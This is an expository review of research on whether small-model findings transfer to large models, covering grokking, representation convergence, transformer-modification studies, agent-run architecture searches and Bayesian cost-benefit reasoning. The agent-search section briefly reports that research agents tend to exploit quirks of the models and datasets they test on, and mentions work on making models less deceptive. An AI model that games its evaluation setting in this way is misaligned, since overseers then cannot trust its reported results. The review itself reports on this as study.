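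Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In their calculations, a two-layer linear network and an attention layer had no conservation laws, except when every layer had a width of one. Real Adam averages its gradients, so this is not a proof about language models. Still, there is little reason to expect the original laws to hold under AdamW. A large model can therefore have the toy model's symmetries without its conservation laws. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that even under gradient flow, some symmetries have no corresponding law.

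### Are the best-known toy phenomena edge cases?

Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that researchers can learn general lessons from small networks, but think they spend too much effort explaining oddities. They call double descent, grokking and lottery tickets edge cases because they challenge common intuitions but do not appear prominently in practical applications. Double descent, for example, generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suitable regularization should remove it. Even so, the papers that introduced the three phenomena had together been cited more than 7,000 times by June 2025.

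They mainly distinguish a narrow explanation, which fits only the effect it was invented for, from a broad theory, which also makes predictions elsewhere. To parody narrow explanations, they rounded networks' weights and counted how many were prime. The count closely tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking, but this gives no reason to think that more prime-valued weights would improve any other network.

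Edge cases can still test broad theories, and studying them sometimes has useful by-products. Work on grokking led to a more numerically stable alternative to softmax, and work on double descent led researchers to reconsider how memorization affects learning. One objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that researchers can predict this better than chance, even if their estimates are noisy.

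Double descent shows how noisy those estimates can be. It became relevant to language models when Kim and colleagues trained them repeatedly on scarce data and found that strong weight decay helped, which agreed with a theory of how regularization removes double descent. But the case also supports Jeffares and van der Schaar's advice, since the useful part was a general theory of regularization.

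### Is a theory of data missing?

Online critics of Simon and colleagues' paper doubted that learning mechanics would be useful. They argued that it has mostly explained effects researchers already knew about, and that simple toy models or experiments could have produced muP, its best practical result. The two-layer linear network that explains muP supports the second claim. One critic added that toy models of superposition had led to more practical tools than much more complicated mathematics had, which favours toy models over elaborate theory.

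Another participant thought the missing piece was a theory of data. They argued that sophisticated theories of training have had so much trouble explaining large language models that the important complexity must lie elsewhere. For example, writing Python code is obviously more like writing Ruby code than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no clear way to derive this from the tasks' loss functions. The no-free-lunch theorem gives this view some support. No learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks, so a network that generalizes must benefit from structure in real data.

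The same theorem implies that the learner also matters, because its assumptions have to suit the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues say that a theory of the data and a theory of training are both necessary, and earlier results support this. Lazy training made image networks much less accurate on the same pictures, which a theory of the data alone could not explain. Language models represent numbers with periodic codes that reflect the decimal system, which a theory of training that ignored the data could not predict.

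### Do capable networks develop the same representations?

If networks learn mainly from structure in the world, different networks might come to represent it in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is happening even between networks trained on images and those trained on text. They suggested three reasons: the more tasks a representation must solve, the fewer representations will work; larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one; and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

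The main measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, it found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted the picture-caption pairs that appeared in both lists. The overlap was greater for better language models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker ones did.

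If representations converge as models improve, that would be better evidence for generalizing between large models than from small models to large ones, because small and weak models are the most likely to differ.

The evidence for the hypothesis also depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks using the similarities between all the examples at once. Two unrelated networks can have a high CKA score if their layers are wide compared with the number of examples. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match well by chance.

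To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and recalculated the best match. They set a threshold t that about 95% of the shuffled scores fell below, and converted the real score s to

(s − t)/(1 − t)

with negative values set to zero. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which examples are close together, but not on the distances between them.

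Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even that conclusion in *Back into Plato's Cave*. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million examples instead of 1,024, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A small collection may contain only a few cars, so a car's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. In a large one, its nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose in the vision model, but captions about the same make in the language model. The overlap between two models of the same kind stayed stable, so a larger collection does not automatically reduce overlap. The overlap between vision and language models also held up when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

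Two later papers disagree about whether the shared structure is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the examples in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree. Better language models shared more links with vision models, which the paper interpreted as global convergence. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the old one.

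Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, correcting the best match among all layers turned an upward trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

Their work includes a toy result that transferred poorly. They proved, for two simple models, how the training procedure and the objective affect which kinds of similarity recur across separate runs. Experiments on those models confirmed the main predictions, but several of them failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

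### What each side would have to show

The optimists' strongest evidence would be a correct theoretical prediction of a number for a large model before anyone measures it. Scaling-law exponents are an obvious target, since no theory can yet predict them reliably from the data and architecture in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues would also have to say in advance which small networks their theory covers. Otherwise, they could dismiss any failure as a special case. To test whether representations are universal, researchers would have to choose the measure and the layers beforehand, then show that small models share the relevant structure with large ones.

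Sceptics would have to show that the conditions for an edge case are unlikely to arise in large models, because its absence from current training runs may be temporary. Those who want a theory of data would need to use the data alone to measure how similar two tasks are, then predict how much training on one improves performance on the other. If the predictions held for several architectures, that would be good evidence that the data matter more than the details of the network.

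## How should a new toy finding be weighed before it is tested on large models?

Testing every small-scale finding on a large model would cost too much, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. In controlled comparisons, only about one in ten published changes to the transformer gave a clear improvement, so one in ten is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new method will help. Experiments on small models can raise or lower that estimate considerably, but they often miss ideas that help only in large models.

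### How often do published improvements hold up?

Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared most of them with a standard 223-million-parameter model, keeping either the parameter count or the computation about the same. Most changes made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly minor (such as a new activation function), used more parameters or computation, or had been developed in the same codebase.

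Mistakes in reimplementing the techniques probably don't explain this. The team asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Lack of tuning is a more plausible explanation, since every method used the same settings. To test this, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182.

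Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, count about five successes among the more than 40 changes in that study. They tested 19 other, mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. The scores of three baseline runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, seven were within the noise, and six were worse.

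Some of the six gains could be luck. With 19 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Two gains survived a correction for multiple comparisons. They came from Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which combines pre-norm and post-norm. But HybridNorm diverged at three billion parameters with all three seeds. So 2 of the 19 methods (11%) succeeded at the first size, and only one (5%) also trained at three billion parameters.

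All seven changes that looked promising at the smaller size and finished training at three billion parameters also beat the baseline there, but their ranking at the smaller size did not predict their ranking at the larger one. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, so the results are not independent confirmations.

### What AI agents' searches add

AI agents can now try hundreds of ideas on small models, and several teams have retested the best ones on larger models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model, and they produced 20 useful changes (Fortune, 2026). In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used agents to design 1,773 variants of linear attention. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with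 labels from a weaker one. Anthropic (2026) later searched for ways to make models less deceptive.

| Search | Small model | Larger model | Result on the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 12 layers | 24 layers | The 20 changes together cut training time by 11% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 20 million parameters | 340 million | 105 of about 150 selected designs did better than existing ones |
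| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 20 million | 1.3 billion | The top five gained 0.77 points on average on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on new ones |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | 4 billion | Claude Sonnet 4 | One method gained 0.5 points, within the noise |
| Anthropic | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | The best method also worked |

These results look better than one in ten, but they cover only ideas that had already passed a screening. In the linear-attention search, 1,350 designs beat the baseline, DeltaNet, at 20 million parameters, and the team retested about a ninth of them. Noise may also account for part of the gains at 1.3 billion parameters. In the same test, Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower overall than DeltaNet, and three of the five new designs gained less than that.

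The method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 relied on the strength of the untuned model's preferences between answers, and those preferences were too weak to use on production data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried only one way of measuring the preferences, so a better one might have worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) warns more generally that agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and datasets they work with.

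Comparing success rates at two sizes gives a transfer rate only if the same ideas were tested at both. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), 32% of an agent's ideas succeeded in a 22-million-parameter image network on CIFAR-100, but only 2 of 18 did on ImageNet. The ImageNet ideas were new, so this drop doesn't show how many of the CIFAR-100 gains would have transferred.

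### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People remember results that spread widely, such as muP, and results that surprised them, such as grokking. Many other results did neither. Companies also rarely publish the ideas that failed in their large runs, which can greatly distort the record. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas transfer, and researchers publish eight of the 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Readers would see 17 cases, nearly half of them successes, although the true rate is 10%.

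The public contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly has the same problem. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. The list of records includes the Muon optimizer but not the ideas that people tried without setting a record. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, or writing down a hypothesis before testing it, which would make failures easier to count.

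### What exactly should transfer, and under what conditions?

Researchers should first state a new finding as a precise claim, because claims about a phenomenon, a mechanism, a number and a ranking need different evidence. For example, "This optimizer is better" is too vague to test, but "This optimizer will need at least 10% fewer tokens than tuned AdamW at one billion parameters" could prove false. Researchers can test such a claim with little compute by predicting the result for their largest toy model before they train it.

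Next, they can change the conditions that the effect might depend on, one at a time:

| Possible condition | Cheap test | Finding that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated data | Generate new examples for every batch, or vary the number of epochs | Grokking |
| Large initial weights | Reduce them by factors of two to ten | Lazy training |
| No sampling noise | Train with several batch sizes | Ordinary sharpness settling at 2/η |
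| An activation that saturates | Replace tanh with ReLU | Most of the apparent compression in hidden layers |
| Plain gradient descent | Use AdamW | Conservation laws for weights |
| A very small task | Enlarge the vocabulary and ask for several answers | Perfect recall in gated convolutions |

If the effect disappears, the next step is to check whether large runs meet the condition. Published training reports give the batch size and optimizer, but usually include less about how often data repeat. How a task's data are encoded can also matter. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work by Miller and colleagues in which certain hidden encodings of the data induced grokking, so a second encoding is worth trying.

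### Does the effect survive a different metric and a fair baseline?

Changing the metric is often the easiest test to run, because researchers can recalculate the result from saved outputs. It can also reveal a failure that the first metric missed. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function, the validation loss was only 2.4% worse, which would have looked nearly harmless by itself, but the average benchmark score fell by 16 points. For comparison, enlarging the baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters raised its score by 1.6 points.

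For a new method, the baseline should get the same number of tuning runs and at least three random seeds. Running a search that can change only the hyperparameters also helps. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) used this approach to separate an agent's architectural ideas from its tuning. Architectural changes produced 81% of the improvement on ordinary text, but tuning alone did better than the full search on molecules written as strings of characters.

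### Does the effect grow, hold or shrink with size?

Because rankings can reverse as models grow, a new method needs tests at several sizes. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few sizes that are far apart. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the gain changes steadily with the logarithm of model size, and each measurement has an error of s. If researchers measure the gain at two sizes and extrapolate to a third, the error becomes

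s√((1 + r)² + r²)

where r is the logarithmic distance from the second size to the third, divided by the distance from the first to the second. Predicting the gain at 10 billion parameters from tests at 10 and 100 million gives r = 2 and an error of 3.6s. Using 50 and 100 million instead gives r ≈ 6.6 and an error of about 10s.

Extrapolating from small models assumes that the trend stays steady at larger sizes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But it concludes that small models alone cannot establish whether a result extends to large ones, so someone has to test the result on a larger model.

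### Four diagnostics for normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues combined several of these checks in their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers. Their procedure is to tune thoroughly at small sizes, examine how the loss changes with size, and then scale up the better design. They trained on random hyperparameter settings at three sizes:

| Model size | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Runs that cost as much as one with a billion parameters |
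|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | 65,536 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 64 |

If training data grow in proportion to model size, as in the last column, the whole comparison used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model. The largest models accounted for the equivalent of four of those runs.

The first check is whether the search came close to the best settings. If it did, and γ hyperparameters matter near the optimum, the share of random settings within δ of the best loss should grow as δ^(γ/2), apart from noise. Pre-norm followed this pattern over a wide range of losses, but post-norm followed it only very close to its best loss, which suggests that post-norm is harder to tune.

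They then checked whether tuning became easier with size. As the pre-norm models grew, more settings gave a loss close to the best one. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs still ended at a clearly worse loss.

The third check found that models with equal loss also had similar benchmark scores, with both designs following the same trend on tasks such as ARC Easy. Equal loss does not guarantee similar scores. It did not produce them in the sigmoid attention result, even though Zhao and colleagues also trained all their models on the same data.

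The last check tested whether scaling laws fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted results at the largest. The pre-norm law predicted them very well and the post-norm law reasonably well. Pre-norm was better over the sizes tested, even though post-norm had about four times as many tuning runs at the two smaller sizes.

The extrapolation to larger sizes was ambiguous, but Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the data were most reliable. Their choice matches current practice, which they already knew, so this was not a blind test. Still, it suggests that a few weeks of small runs could have settled much of a question that took researchers nearly three years.

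### A worked example for a new optimizer

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a base rate with test results:

new odds = old odds × (chance of passing if the gain transfers) / (chance of passing if it does not)

Suppose a new optimizer trains small models 20% faster, and the claim is that at least half of this gain will remain at 10 billion parameters. A prior of 10% is in line with the two transformer comparisons, although those tested architectures rather than optimizers. All the other numbers here are illustrative:

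| Evidence | Chance of passing if the gain transfers | Chance of passing if it does not | Odds after passing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Gain survives equal tuning | 90% | 30% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Gain holds over three sizes | 80% | 20% | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Another team reproduces it in its own code | 80% | 40% | 8 to 3 | 73% |

If the optimizer failed the size test after passing the tuning test, its probability would fall from 25% to 8%.

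The probabilities in the table are calculated as if the tests were independent, which they rarely are. A single flaw, such as the poorly shuffled data in the original Sophia experiments, could let a new optimizer pass both the tuning test and the size test. Suppose that an optimizer whose gain will not transfer has a 50% chance of passing the size test once it has passed the tuning test, instead of 20%. The probability that a gain will transfer is then 35% instead of 57% after two passed tests, and 52% instead of 73% after all three. Reproducing the result in separate code is valuable because that code is less likely to have the same flaw.

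### Why a claimed mechanism needs different evidence

There is no comparable base rate for mechanisms. Induction heads, superposition and periodic number codes are famous partly because researchers found them in large models, so they cannot show how often mechanisms transfer. Equal tuning also matters less, because claims about mechanisms don't rank one method above another. The most useful small-scale test is to train with new data in every batch, AdamW and an ordinary activation function, and check whether the mechanism still forms.

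The decisive test also costs much less, because researchers can use an open model that someone else has already trained. They look for the mechanism in that model, then change or remove it and measure the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a mechanism has a 30% chance of transferring before any tests. A mechanism that will transfer has an 80% chance of still forming under realistic training conditions, and one that won't has a 20% chance. Passing that test raises the probability of transfer to 63%. If an intervention in a seven-billion-parameter model has an 80% chance of succeeding for a mechanism that will transfer and a 10% chance for one that won't, a success would then raise the probability to 93%.

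That figure is only the probability that the mechanism exists in large models. How much the mechanism contributes to their behaviour needs a separate estimate, as the case of induction heads showed.

### Ideas that help only at scale

Good ideas can also fail small tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit grows with computation. The first was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the second was the move from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but it suggests that tests at a single small size can undervalue the most important ideas. For example, if a method's speedup grows as C^0.1, where C is computation, a method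 that gives no speedup in a small test would be about 2.5 times as fast as the existing method with 10,000 times the computation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Developers were rapidly increasing computation, so they may have looked mainly for ideas that help at large scale. If so, the history reflects what they searched for and does not show that useful ideas generally need scale.

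Noise causes false negatives too. A change with a real gain of 0.2 points would beat the baseline by two standard deviations in only about 15% of single runs, given the variation that Zhao and colleagues measured. It would pass their correction for multiple comparisons in about 2%. Combining QK-norm with a different gated activation gave a result within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters but the highest score at three billion. An incomplete implementation can also hide a gain. Zhao and colleagues found that HyperConnections, which adds extra paths between layers, made models worse, but their code could not support part of the original design.

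### When a weak belief justifies a large test

A test is worth running if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × d × B > C

Here p is the probability that the idea works at scale, d is the chance that the test detects this, B is the benefit of adopting the idea, and C is the cost of the test. If data grow in proportion to model size, a test at a tenth of the full size takes about 1% of the full run's computation. Suppose the test would detect a real gain 80% of the time. For an optimizer expected to save 15% of the full run's computation, the test is worthwhile if p is above about 8%, so the base rate alone could justify testing. If the expected saving is only 2%, p has to be above about 63%. The required p is lower if later runs can also use the idea, and higher if adopting it could make an expensive run diverge.

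Researchers studying changes made after pretraining can sometimes avoid the transfer problem by searching for methods on the large model itself. Anthropic had an agent look for ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used only about 2,000 training examples, so each trial took little computation. Changes to pretraining need a new training run for every trial, so researchers can only afford to start with small models.
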